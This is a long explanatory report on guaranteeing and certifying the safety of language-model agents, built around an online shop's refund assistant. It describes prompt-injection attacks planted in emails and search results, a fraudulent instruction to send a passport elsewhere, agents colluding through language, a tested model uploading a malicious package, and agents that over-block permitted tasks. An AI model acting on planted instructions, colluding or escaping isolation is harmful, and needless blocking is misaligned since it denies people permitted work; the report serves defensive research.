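Under this guarantee, no call that breaks a contract reaches a tool. The guarantee holds only if the surrounding software reports every call accurately and leaves the agent no other route to the tools. The contracts must also express what the shop wants. A language model drafts them from policy documents, and people review them before use. The shop doesn't have to trust the model that runs the agent, so it can replace that model and keep the contracts.

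In the main experiment, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 40 tasks in each of seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
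| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent barely reduced the number of tasks completed and added about 0.14 seconds to a typical one. The agent given only written instructions became much too cautious as the rules multiplied, completing 18% of permitted tasks that had ten or more rules. With a weaker Google model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though the agent using ContrAgent completed fewer permitted tasks, at 68%.

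These results probably overstate how well the contracts would work in practice. The contracts came from the same structured procedures that determined which tasks were forbidden, whereas a real shop's policy is often vague or incomplete. Xiao and colleagues also applied the contracts to recorded runs by 23 models and caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, but only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the misses mainly to gaps in what the contracts covered. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

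ContrAgent was also tested on recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an email or search result. The contracts blocked an action if its target, such as a recipient's address, came from a tool's output rather than the user and wasn't legitimate for the task. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the contracts wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless work. However, the lists of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real product wouldn't have. Because the runs were recordings, the test also couldn't show what the agents would have done after being blocked.

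Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a checkpoint in front of the tools can't stop them. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it wrote to the user.

### Requiring a proof for each action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose that an agent attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the Airlock can be fairly simple. The agent can get its proofs from any source, including another AI model, because the Airlock rejects incorrect ones.

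Their example is a travel agent working for a family. It may spend at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's company a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then asks for a rating, but the hotel gets only 5. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects that action too, without needing to detect the fraud.

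To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that the system complies with the contract in state s. Each tool T comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that state s′ could arise while T runs on input i, starting from s. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

It must prove this for every starting state that satisfies the contract and fits what it can see. The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, the agent could use a tool in a situation the model doesn't cover, and the statement would be true only because there was no outcome s′ to check.

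Suppose the online shop allows at most $5,000 in refunds a day and has already committed $4,970. If the assistant requests a $15 refund, the total could stay at $4,970 if the payment fails or rise to $4,985 if it succeeds. Both are within the budget, so the assistant can prove that the request is safe. A $40 refund could bring the total to $5,010, so no such proof exists. The shop doesn't need to set a separate limit for each refund.

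Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment while it is in force, even if the agent is malicious. They have also checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The guarantee relies on conditions about everything except the agent's intentions:

- Coverage means that each tool's model includes everything that could happen while the tool runs. If the payment company can add a fee that the model leaves out, the assistant could prove that a refund fits the budget when it doesn't.
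- Fidelity means that the system's records continue to describe the world correctly.
- Adequacy means that complying with the contract is enough for the protection the parties want.
- Isolation means that the agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock has approved.

The proof checker and the rest of the Airlock must also work correctly. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract and can end it at a deadline, and somebody must prove in advance that this routine keeps to the contract.

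### Combining verified modules

Writing all these models and proofs for every new product would be a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools into modules, each with its own records, models, and proofs of coverage and fidelity. A shop could use one module for payments and another for deliveries, and reuse the proofs that come with them.

Each module also describes what can change while none of its tools is running. For example, a parcel keeps moving while the payment tool runs, and an earlier payment can go through while the assistant asks about a parcel. The combined model of the two modules allows a change only if each module's model allows its part of that change.

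The theorem on combining modules also requires the modules to be compatible, meaning that running two of them together must not affect either one in a way its own proofs don't cover. If every module has coverage and fidelity, and the modules are compatible, then the combined system has coverage and fidelity too. This is because compatibility means that any change in the whole system splits into one permitted change per module, and each module's own proofs cover its part.

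This is a compositional guarantee, and the earlier shared-password example shows how it can fail. The payment module's proofs assume that only the module's own routine can send payment instructions, and that the routine records each instruction before sending it. If the shop gives the delivery firm the password, the delivery agent can send payments that never appear in the records. The proofs are still mathematically correct, but they no longer apply to the shop's system.

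Adequacy doesn't carry over from the modules in the same way. Suppose the shop pays refunds through two payment companies. Each module might guarantee that actual spending (a₁ or a₂) never exceeds the amount in its records (b₁ or b₂). To keep total spending within a budget B, the shop's contract must also require b₁ + b₂ ≤ B. Neither module can guarantee this, because neither contains the other's records.

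Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiment, so the share of tasks that would be blocked or fail is unknown. An agent might take too long to find a proof, or a tool's model might allow so many outcomes that no useful call is provably safe. For the shop, most proofs would involve simple arithmetic, and language models can already write formal proofs at scale. Writing the right contract may be harder. The researchers give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

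### Guarantees with probabilities

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that holds with a known probability. They argue that checking an agent's actions at only one point is not enough, because the information needed to judge them becomes available at different times.

Their example is a robot in a care home, told to visit three residents and bring them water if needed. Before it sets off, a user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. Once the robot has sensor data, an operational layer checks whether conditions are suitable and removes from the plan a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot if someone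 steps into the corridor. Each layer guarantees the assumption that the next layer relies on.

The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O),

where U, O and F stand for the three layers' guarantees. If the three factors are 99%, 98% and 99%, the robot is safe in about 96% of cases. This formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because the second and third factors are measured only in cases where the earlier layers worked.

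Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound for testers who know only how often each layer fails and how often each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. It starts from the valid lower bound P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2 and adds the failure rates of all three pairs. Suppose the layers share a language model and all fail in the same 10% of cases. The starting value is 70%, and the three pairs add 10 percentage points each, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100% when the robot succeeds only 90% of the time. Adding only two-thirds of the pairs' total would give a valid bound, which here is 90%.

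The error matters because shared failures are one of the main difficulties Bensalem and colleagues discuss. The product formula avoids this problem, but its factors are hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so a thousand steps in one conversation aren't a thousand independent tests. The uncertainty grows with every layer, and testers must remeasure the probabilities whenever someone updates the model.

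The paper illustrates its bounds with made-up estimates rather than an experiment. It also acknowledges that a layer could achieve perfect safety by blocking every action, and its framework doesn't measure the resulting loss of usefulness.

Their claim that three layers are "structurally required" is also weaker than it sounds, because they would count a single program that performed all three checks at the right times as a three-stage design. The argument is therefore about when checks happen. It fits robots better than the refund assistant, which has no moving parts for a functional layer to control.

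### Injecting faults between components

The refund assistant also has to cope when other components fail or return bad information. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes testing this by causing such failures deliberately. The framework is for several agents that share a memory and use outside services. It records every message, tool call and change to the memory, and checks the record against two kinds of contract. A step contract applies to a single action and might require that an agent have permission to use a tool, while a trace contract applies to the whole run and might require that the agents make progress rather than pass a task back and forth.

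Testers then disturb the system by making a service time out, returning out-of-date search results or planting a misleading note in the shared memory. Software looks for the smallest disturbance that makes the system break a trace contract. It saves the details so that developers can repeat the failure and check whether they have fixed it.

One contract, for containment, requires the system to detect a fault within a set number of steps and respond within another set number, perhaps by trying again or asking a person. Suppose a tester makes the delivery agent repeat last week's report on a parcel. The refund assistant passes if it detects the old date and requests a new report before paying.

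The tester knows that the report is out of date, but in real use an old report may look exactly like a current one, and then nobody can tell that the system has missed a fault. The tests can find weaknesses, but they can't guarantee that the system will limit the effects of faults the testers didn't try.

The framework can give a firmer guarantee about permissions. A checkpoint allows, rewrites or blocks each outside action. For example, it could replace a large refund with a request for a manager's approval. The guarantee holds if every action passes through the checkpoint and the permissions are right. Paduraru and colleagues leave the full experiment to later work, so they give no figures for prevented harm or blocked tasks. They plan to report broken contracts and failed tasks separately, which would show whether a system stayed safe by doing very little.

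### The cost of blocking

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always mean that tasks get completed safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customers' transactions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this shortfall the verifier tax.

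The two figures measure different things. ContrAgent's 90% success rate covers only tasks that the procedures permitted, so a safe way to complete them existed. ContrAgent also tells a blocked agent which rule it broke and sometimes what to do next. These differences may explain part of the large gap between the figures, but nobody has compared the two safeguards on the same tasks.

To avoid being misled, the shop could measure the share of refund requests that the assistant handles correctly without breaking any rule. If the assistant blocked all 100 requests, it would break no rules but score zero.

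Writing the rules is another weak point. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a mistranslated rule is dangerous because the software enforces it as written and reports no problem. ContrAgent therefore translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to check.

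Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, partly because each relies on only one or two studies. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, so the 5% figure is a warning about what can happen but not an estimate for other products.

### Why several agents are harder to verify

The number of situations to check can grow exponentially as agents are added. Suppose a simple agent has 100 possible states. A program can easily examine all of them and see whether the agent can reach a forbidden one. Ten such agents have up to 100¹⁰ combined states, and a program that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years.

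Computer scientists describe this as a change of complexity class, a category of problems that need similar computing resources. If one machine's states and transitions are all listed, the time needed to check whether it can reach a forbidden state grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. For a group of machines described separately, the same problem is PSPACE-complete. Every known general method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of machines, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists.

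Some groups of agents are still practical to check. Spera's closure takes little time to compute because capabilities only accumulate, so the program doesn't have to follow every combination of states. Contracts can also avoid the explosion of combinations, because engineers check each component separately and then check that the contracts fit together. But someone has to find contracts that guarantee something useful and that the components can satisfy.

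*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) shows that this can work in a simple environment. In one example, three agents move through a maze, one like a chess knight, one like a rook and one like a king, and press plates to open gates for each other. The researchers' software divides the team's task into smaller contracts, each with a required probability of success, and trains the agents to meet them. The teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, with five training runs on each.

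The agents in the maze don't communicate in ordinary language. The designers listed every event that matters, such as pressing the blue plate, and assumed that an idle agent doesn't interfere with the others. The online shop can't list everything the delivery agent might write, or how each message might affect its own agent.

No approach in the survey by Dantas and colleagues combines all the properties one would want: rejecting every unsafe plan, accepting every safe one, working on large systems, capturing what people meant by their requirements, and leaving the agent useful. ContrAgent, the Airlock and the three-layer design don't yet offer guarantees for several agents working together. Paduraru and colleagues' framework does cover several agents, but mostly by testing them. So none of these provides a general way to guarantee the behaviour of language-model agents however people connect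 them.

Bensalem and colleagues give one reason their design doesn't extend easily. Its user layer checks whether a person had the authority to give an instruction, but an agent may also act on messages from other agents. They suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. In the shop, this layer could reject a message from the delivery agent claiming that a manager had approved a refund, unless the shop's own records confirmed the approval. The layer couldn't detect a false message that was properly authorised.

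### Which claims can be guaranteed?

A shop can guarantee some claims about its assistant now by enforcing them. It can only measure others, and some claims don't yet have an agreed specification.

| Kind of claim | Example | Available support |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable now | No refund exceeds the authorised limit | Software blocks the action |
| Measurable only statistically | The model correctly understands 99% of messages about returns | Tests on a sample of such messages |
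| No agreed specification | The assistant never manipulates customers | Human judgement, or tests of a narrower claim |

A software checkpoint can enforce spending limits, permissions and the order of actions if every route to the tools passes through it. Even then, it can only enforce rules about what it can observe. It can require a record that the kettle came back before the shop pays, but it can't verify that the record is true. If the delivery agent mistakes a return label for a returned parcel, the assistant could pay the wrong customer without breaking the rule.

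Testers can estimate statistically how often the delivery agent makes that mistake. If they try 300 independent, representative cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass all 300 with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This result is little evidence of how the agent handles unusual messages that weren't in the sample, or customers who deliberately try to cause mistakes.

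Manipulation is harder because people don't agree on exactly what it is. Suppose the assistant writes, "Most customers keep the item and accept $15." This could be useful information, or pressure on a customer entitled to a full refund. It depends on whether the statement is true, what else the assistant has told her, and perhaps how she feels about asking again. Harmful advice raises similar problems, since the same medical suggestion can help one person and injure another.

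Agents can also collude through ordinary language. Two pricing agents might tell each other that "healthy margins" are important and then both raise their prices. A contract could cap the prices, but it would need a definition of collusion to distinguish an agreement from harmless conversation about the market.

Developers can replace such a claim with one they can measure, for example that reviewers flagged fewer than 1% of replies as manipulative. This is useful, but the new claim is about the reviewers' judgements. Ciliberto and colleagues do something similar with the hotels. The family and the travel company agree in advance on an AI model to rate them, and the Airlock can then guarantee that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. It can't guarantee that the family will like the hotel, or that the owner didn't write the description to impress the model.

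One could object that the enforceable claims leave out what people fear most. A limit on refunds seems trivial compared with preventing an AI system from deceiving people, attacking computer networks or escaping its developer's control.

But many serious harms require an action that software can block. An agent that steals data has to send it somewhere, and one that attacks a network has to connect to it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to upload its malicious package to a public library before the package could run on anyone's computer. A checkpoint that blocked all uploads outside the test could have stopped that upload without anyone interpreting the model's reasoning or deciding whether it was misaligned.

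This reply works best for tools with narrow functions. A rule about refunds is easy to enforce when the tool accepts only an order number and an amount. An agent that can write and run its own programs effectively has one tool with countless possible effects, so its developer can learn little about what it might do from a list of permitted tool calls. The developer then has to rely mainly on isolation, which failed in OpenAI's tests.

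The assistant can also cause some harms through a person instead of a tool. It might persuade an employee to approve an undeserved refund, using only the conversation it is supposed to have. If employees' payments go through the same checkpoint, the spending limit will still hold, but the software won't detect that the assistant misled the employee.

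## What would compositional assurance add to a certification scheme?

An online shop can enforce some claims about its refund assistant and measure others, but it lacks facts that only the suppliers of its bought components have. A certification scheme could require suppliers to provide those facts in a form the shop can reason with. Researchers have published proposals for most parts of such a scheme, and the rest can be inferred from how assume-guarantee contracts work.

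### What a component certificate would contain

The idea of a certificate with conditions comes from machinery. *Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of tractors that let attached equipment control their speed and steering. There are too many tractors and attachments to analyse every pairing in advance, so independent experts would certify that a machine provides a safety guarantee if its surroundings meet certain demands. When a farmer connects two machines, software checks whether each meets the other's demands. A certificate can also require measurements at the time of use, because the researchers don't assume that safe components make a safe whole. They had been working on these certificates for more than ten years by the time of *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024).

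*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for AI agents. It records what the agent may do, the test scenarios, the results, a verdict and the date. A digital signature ties it to one version of the agent's code, its model and the rulebook behind the tests. A change to any of these voids the certificate, which also expires after a set time. It has no field for what the agent assumes about other suppliers' components.

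Two other proposals fill some of the gaps. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* attaches a measured value to each safety claim and suggests adding a confidence interval. Nugteren proposes that providers document how their agents behave under competitive and cooperative pressure, and state explicitly if they haven't tested them with other agents.

A certificate for the delivery firm's agent might look like this, with invented entries:

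| Field | Entry | Published or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Parcel agent 4.2, with version numbers for its model, instructions and tracking software | Published |
| Tested conditions | 1,000 questions in English from online shops, each about one domestic parcel | Published |
| Assumptions | Depot staff scan returned parcels correctly; every question includes a valid parcel number | Published, for machinery |
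| Guarantees | The agent wrongly reports a return in under 0.7% of answers (95% confidence); software prevents it from changing parcel records | Published, in separate proposals |
| Known interactions | Some shops' models mistake "return label issued" for "returned" | Inferred from aviation data sheets |
| Not tested | Messages from customers or their agents; hidden instructions; other languages | Published |
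| Expiry | After six months, or when any listed version changes | Published |

The 0.7% figure would follow from two wrong reports in the 1,000 tests. The guarantee about parcel records needs no error rate because software enforces it.

### What the integrator would do

The shop would first check the assumptions, as integrators of aircraft software already do. It might ask the depot for its stock counts and find that staff wrongly scan a parcel as returned in 0.5% of cases. It would then test the connection by running 300 conversations with the real delivery agent, including some in which the agent answers "return label issued". If the shop's model never misread an answer, the shop could be 95% confident that the model misreads answers in under 1% of such conversations.

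Suppose software also blocks every refund until the assistant has recorded a return. A customer can then get a refund for a kettle she kept only if the depot, the delivery agent or the shop's model makes a mistake. The error rates add up to

0.5% + 0.7% + 1% = 2.2%.

The shop could be at least 90% confident in this bound, since either of the two 95% estimates might be wrong. The bound applies only if the shop's real cases resemble the tested ones. This calculation is an inference from contract theory, and none of the published proposals includes it for agents from different suppliers.

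The shop would put all this into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim would be the 2.2% bound, supported by the depot's counts, the delivery firm's certificate and the shop's own tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that companies date this evidence, link it to particular versions and compare each new version with the last. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, adds that whenever a component changes, its developers should mark as out of date every check that depended on the old version.

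### Three changes to the refund assistant

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery firm replaces its agent's language model | The depot's counts; the block on changing parcel records; the shop's refund limit | The 1,000 parcel questions; the shop's 300 conversations |
| The shop gives its assistant an email tool | The depot's counts; the delivery agent's certificate; the refund limit, if email can't trigger payments | Every claim about where customer data can go; the 300 conversations, if the assistant also reads incoming email |
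| The shop lets customers' own agents contact its assistant | The depot's counts; the refund limit; the delivery agent's certificate, if outside agents can't contact that agent | The 300 conversations, now with outside agents taking part |

These answers are inferred from what each piece of evidence depends on. Under Tuan and Sanyal's stricter rule, a new model would void the whole certificate, even the guarantee about parcel records, which doesn't depend on the model. Their rule is easier to apply, but it makes suppliers repeat work.

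The delivery firm can't rely on an unchanged average score when it tests its new model, because the model might have improved on ordinary parcels and become worse on lost ones. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes setting a maximum acceptable decline for each group of cases and keeping the old model unless tests show that the new one stays within every limit. It also warns against releasing a model merely because testers found no statistically significant decline. A new model that answered 50 questions without a mistake, for example, could still have a true error rate of almost 6%.

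Screening can miss faults too. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with software components for robots in which checks before an upgrade caught 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 sound ones. So the shop would have to keep monitoring the delivery agent after an upgrade passed.

The email tool causes a different problem. Suppose the shop had installed a filter that passes only parcel numbers to the delivery agent, and concluded that purchase histories can't leave the shop. The filter still works, but the assistant can now email a purchase history to anyone. Repeating the old tests wouldn't reveal this, because the assistant had no email tool in them. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar effect when AI models repeatedly revised agents' software. Some revisions passed all the original tests but became unsafe when authorisation started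 to depend on something new. Rejecting a faulty revision didn't always help, because the version already in use could be unsafe too.

The customer's agent has no certificate, so the shop should treat its messages as unverified claims. If the agent says a return is "registered", the shop's assistant still has to ask the delivery agent. A small redesign can also help more than another round of tests. The shop could ask the delivery firm to send a fixed code for "returned" or "not returned" alongside its sentence, and have software read the code. The shop's model would then have no part in deciding whether the kettle came back. Once the delivery firm had tested the code to the same standard, the bound would fall from 2.2% to 1.2%, and no outside agent could raise it by confusing the model.

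### Rules for combining claims automatically

Zhao's framework, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, would automate this tedious tracking as part of developers' process for building and releasing software. Each claim becomes a record with six fields: the property's name, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence field includes a digital fingerprint of the file in question, so software can detect if someone has replaced that file.

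Three kinds of rule then produce new claims from old ones. Propagation rules cover what happens to a claim when developers transform the thing it describes. For example, a dataset may be certified free of personal information, but a model trained on data may reveal parts of that data. Zhao therefore replaces the yes-or-no claim with a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data. Aggregation rules combine claims about several components. Dependency rules make one claim valid only if others are.

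Zhao applies the rules to a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The new figure is a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This is correct for the collection but not necessarily for the answers. If 80% of customers' questions concerned the new documents, the relevant average would be 83%.

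Another of Zhao's examples combines two models that vote on each answer, one with a robustness score of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative estimate for the pair, but the pair could score lower still. If the scores are the shares of correct answers under attack, the models could fail on different questions, one on 20% and the other on 40%, leaving only 40% that both answer correctly. The pair would then score 0.4 if it chose the wrong answer whenever the models disagreed.

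The dependency rule also has a gap. Zhao's formula makes accurate documents and a good search tool necessary for the claim that the chatbot is truthful, but the sample release policy treats them as sufficient. A chatbot could find the right document and still misquote it.

Developers could replace these rules with better ones, and the framework would still save work, because when a component changes, software follows the recorded dependencies and rechecks only the claims that rely on that component. The software can also act on results from real use. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which exceeds a 4% limit, so the software restores the previous version.

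But the software can only follow dependencies that somebody has recorded. If nobody had recorded that the claim about purchase histories relied on the assistant having no other way to send messages, the claim would stay marked as valid after the shop added email. Zhao offers the case study as a proof of concept and doesn't measure how often such omissions would occur.

### When nobody controls both agents

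The shop can demand a certificate from the delivery firm because it is the firm's customer. It has no such influence over the maker of a shopper's agent. Nugteren's remedies are mainly for exchanges like this, in which no company sees the whole exchange.

Nugteren recommends testing different kinds of situation, including competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with systems that have other objectives, rather than every possible partner. The delivery firm could test how its agent responds when another agent insists that a parcel has arrived, or when two agents give opposite instructions about the same parcel. This is far more practical, but the results would still depend on how well the invented partners resembled real ones.

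Nugteren would also match duties to what each company can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact and what they haven't tested. The companies that build and use systems would be mainly responsible for testing them where they are used. In the shop's case, the AI company would disclose whether it had tested the model with other companies' agents, and the shop would test the conversation about the kettle.

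Some problems appear only when several companies' agents interact, so Nugteren proposes shared test environments where providers can connect their agents before customers do. The European standards bodies would write the procedures into standards only after piloting them.

To help investigate incidents, agents would have verifiable identifiers, and companies would keep structured logs detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events. How much they record and how long they keep it would depend on the risk. The AI Office would develop procedures for investigations that involve several providers, and users and researchers could report incidents that no single provider would notice.

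The identifiers build on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an identifier for each running copy of an agent. The identifier could link to the agent's certificates and to a legally responsible person or company, whose identity could stay hidden unless an investigator needed it. If an agent created helpers to do parts of a task, their identifiers could link them to the original agent. Identifiers need cryptographic protection against forgery. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use identifiers to pick out valuable targets.

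Some of these duties, including the interaction tests, would apply only to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they would not cover the refund assistant. Nugteren therefore also suggests that the Commission consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list.

### Finding out who caused a failure

Nugteren cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) to support the case for coordinated investigations. The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts identified the decisive error in each failure, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked AI models to find these errors.

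Nugteren's two figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods, both using GPT-4o. The first comes from reading the whole log at once, which was best for naming the agent but found the right step only about 9% of the time. The second comes from reading one step at a time, which was best for finding the step but named the right agent in only about 32% of cases. The three experts also spent about 84 hours between them, which is more work than Nugteren suggests.

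AI models have become better at this. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same failures. Given the whole log at once, it found the exact step in 28% of cases. With a method that picks out related steps and presents them together, it found the step in 46.2% and the agent in 69.6%. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because Luo and colleagues always gave it the correct answer to the original task, while Zhang and colleagues did so in only half of their tests.

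Long logs are still difficult. With two cheaper models, the new method found the exact step in only 22% to 24% of 1,140 failures, which averaged 156 steps each. It came within five steps in about a third.

Better logs also make failures easier to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of only what each agent wrote with complete logs, which also recorded what each agent received and how developers had set up the system. On 220 failures, complete logs raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%, and the responsible step from 17% to 30%. Rerunning the systems from suspicious points raised accuracy for steps to 33%.

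What gets recorded can matter even more. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in simulated workflows and gave the logs to five leading models. When the logs had only the fields that two common logging formats provide, the models detected almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With full logs, they located it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The crucial information missing from the limited logs was which record a component had selected. Zhu and Pu planted only one family of faults, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

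In the kettle example, investigators couldn't explain the undeserved refund from a log showing that the shopping agent sent the word "registered". They would also need to see that the delivery agent had only issued a label. The shop has no copy of that message because it passed between two other companies' agents.

### Who would be liable?

Even perfect logs wouldn't settle which component was responsible. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the shopping agent caused the undeserved refund, because it made the first decisive mistake when it turned a label into a registered return. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake. Under their rule, the shop's assistant would be responsible if it was supposed to check with the delivery agent. Some researchers now accept several defensible answers for one failure, according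 to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

The law may assign liability regardless of which component failed. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent that screens new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. They report that Vietnam's law on money laundering would make the bank, not the company that supplied the agent, liable for a missed match.

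An integrator in the bank's position would want to recover its losses from a supplier that was at fault. The shop and the delivery firm could use conditional certificates to divide such losses. The delivery firm would pay if its agent broke a guarantee while the assumptions held, and the shop would pay if it had let an assumption fail. This division is an inference from contract theory, not an established legal rule. A certificate doesn't by itself create a legal guarantee, so the companies would have to write the division into their agreement. The maker of the shopping agent has no agreement with the shop, so a court would have to apply general law.

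### Cost, secrecy, expiry and false confidence

Small firms might struggle to pay for certification. Certificates would save the most testing when many customers share a supplier. If 200 shops relied on the delivery firm's 1,000 tests and each ran 300 of its own, they would need 61,000 test conversations in total, compared with 260,000 if every shop ran all 1,300 itself. A small supplier with two customers would reduce the total only from 2,600 to 1,600, and would have to pay for the certificate out of much lower sales. Requiring full certificates from everyone could therefore favour large suppliers. These figures are illustrative, and the real cost per test would vary a great deal.

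Suppliers may also object that certificates would expose trade secrets. Most of the entries concern how a component behaves, so the delivery firm wouldn't have to reveal its model or instructions. Schneider and colleagues would let suppliers leave out internal details to protect their intellectual property. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a proof that lets a customer confirm a formal claim without learning the private data behind it. Such a proof could show that a payment stayed within a limit, but not that 1,000 test questions resembled the ones customers ask. Known failures are harder to share because attackers could exploit them, but the delivery firm could give that list to its customers alone, in confidence.

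Frequent updates would make certificates expire quickly. This is partly intended, since a certificate for last month's agent may be wrong about this month's. Suppliers could reduce the burden by announcing updates early, as well as by keeping old versions available. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers rerun a collection of past failures before each release, with stricter checks for agents that use powerful tools than for assistants that can only read information. It acknowledges that this can delay improvements. If an urgent security fix had to go out before the tests were finished, the shop could pause automatic refunds until they were.

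False confidence is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to be open about their methods.

An honest certifier can mislead people too. Under Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, an agent is "Approved" if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios. It could fail 50 scenarios out of 1,000 and still qualify, even if all 50 involved paying refunds above the limit. The scenarios may also leave out important rules. In their pilot, the best method for generating scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, although they say a valid certificate needs at least 95%. Its scenarios exposed only 40% of the faults the researchers had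 planted.

A certifier could avoid the first problem by reporting each guarantee separately and treating any breach of a strict rule as a failure. Listing what nobody tested would help with the second, provided buyers read it.

A precise total can also make a weak assumption easy to miss. If depot staff actually made scanning mistakes in 5% of cases, the shop's bound would be 6.7% instead of 2.2%, however accurate the other tests were.

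## Would testing whole systems or auditing developers work better?

Component certificates require a lot from suppliers, and one weak assumption can invalidate the guarantee an integrator derives from them. An online shop could instead test its finished refund assistant, or regulators could audit the companies that train the models rather than the products. Each approach finds problems that the other misses, and there is still a good case for checking models as well.

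### Testing the whole system

A whole-system test doesn't require a theory of how the parts combine. The shop connects its model to the real records tool, payment tool and delivery agent, sends in a few hundred invented refund requests, and counts how many the assistant settles correctly. This directly measures what the shop cares about. It can also reveal faults that nobody thought to mention in a contract. For example, the connecting software might cut off long messages, so the model never reads the sentence where the customer admits she kept the kettle.

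But the result applies to only one configuration. The assistant has five parts, counting the shop's own software. If each part changes every two months, on different dates, the shop will have 30 new configurations a year to test. At 300 conversations each, that makes 9,000 conversations a year, which is probably manageable because software can run them. If three versions of each part are in use, a certifier that wanted to approve every combination in advance would have to test 3⁵ = 243 of them, which would take 72,900 conversations.

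Rare failures also need far more testing. To be 95% confident that the assistant makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, the shop would need about 30,000 representative conversations with no serious mistakes.

Some products don't have a fixed configuration. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent may find and choose a suitable service while it works. An agent that picks from ten services at each of four steps can assemble 10,000 different supply chains, and its developer may not know in advance which services exist.

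### Outcomes without causes

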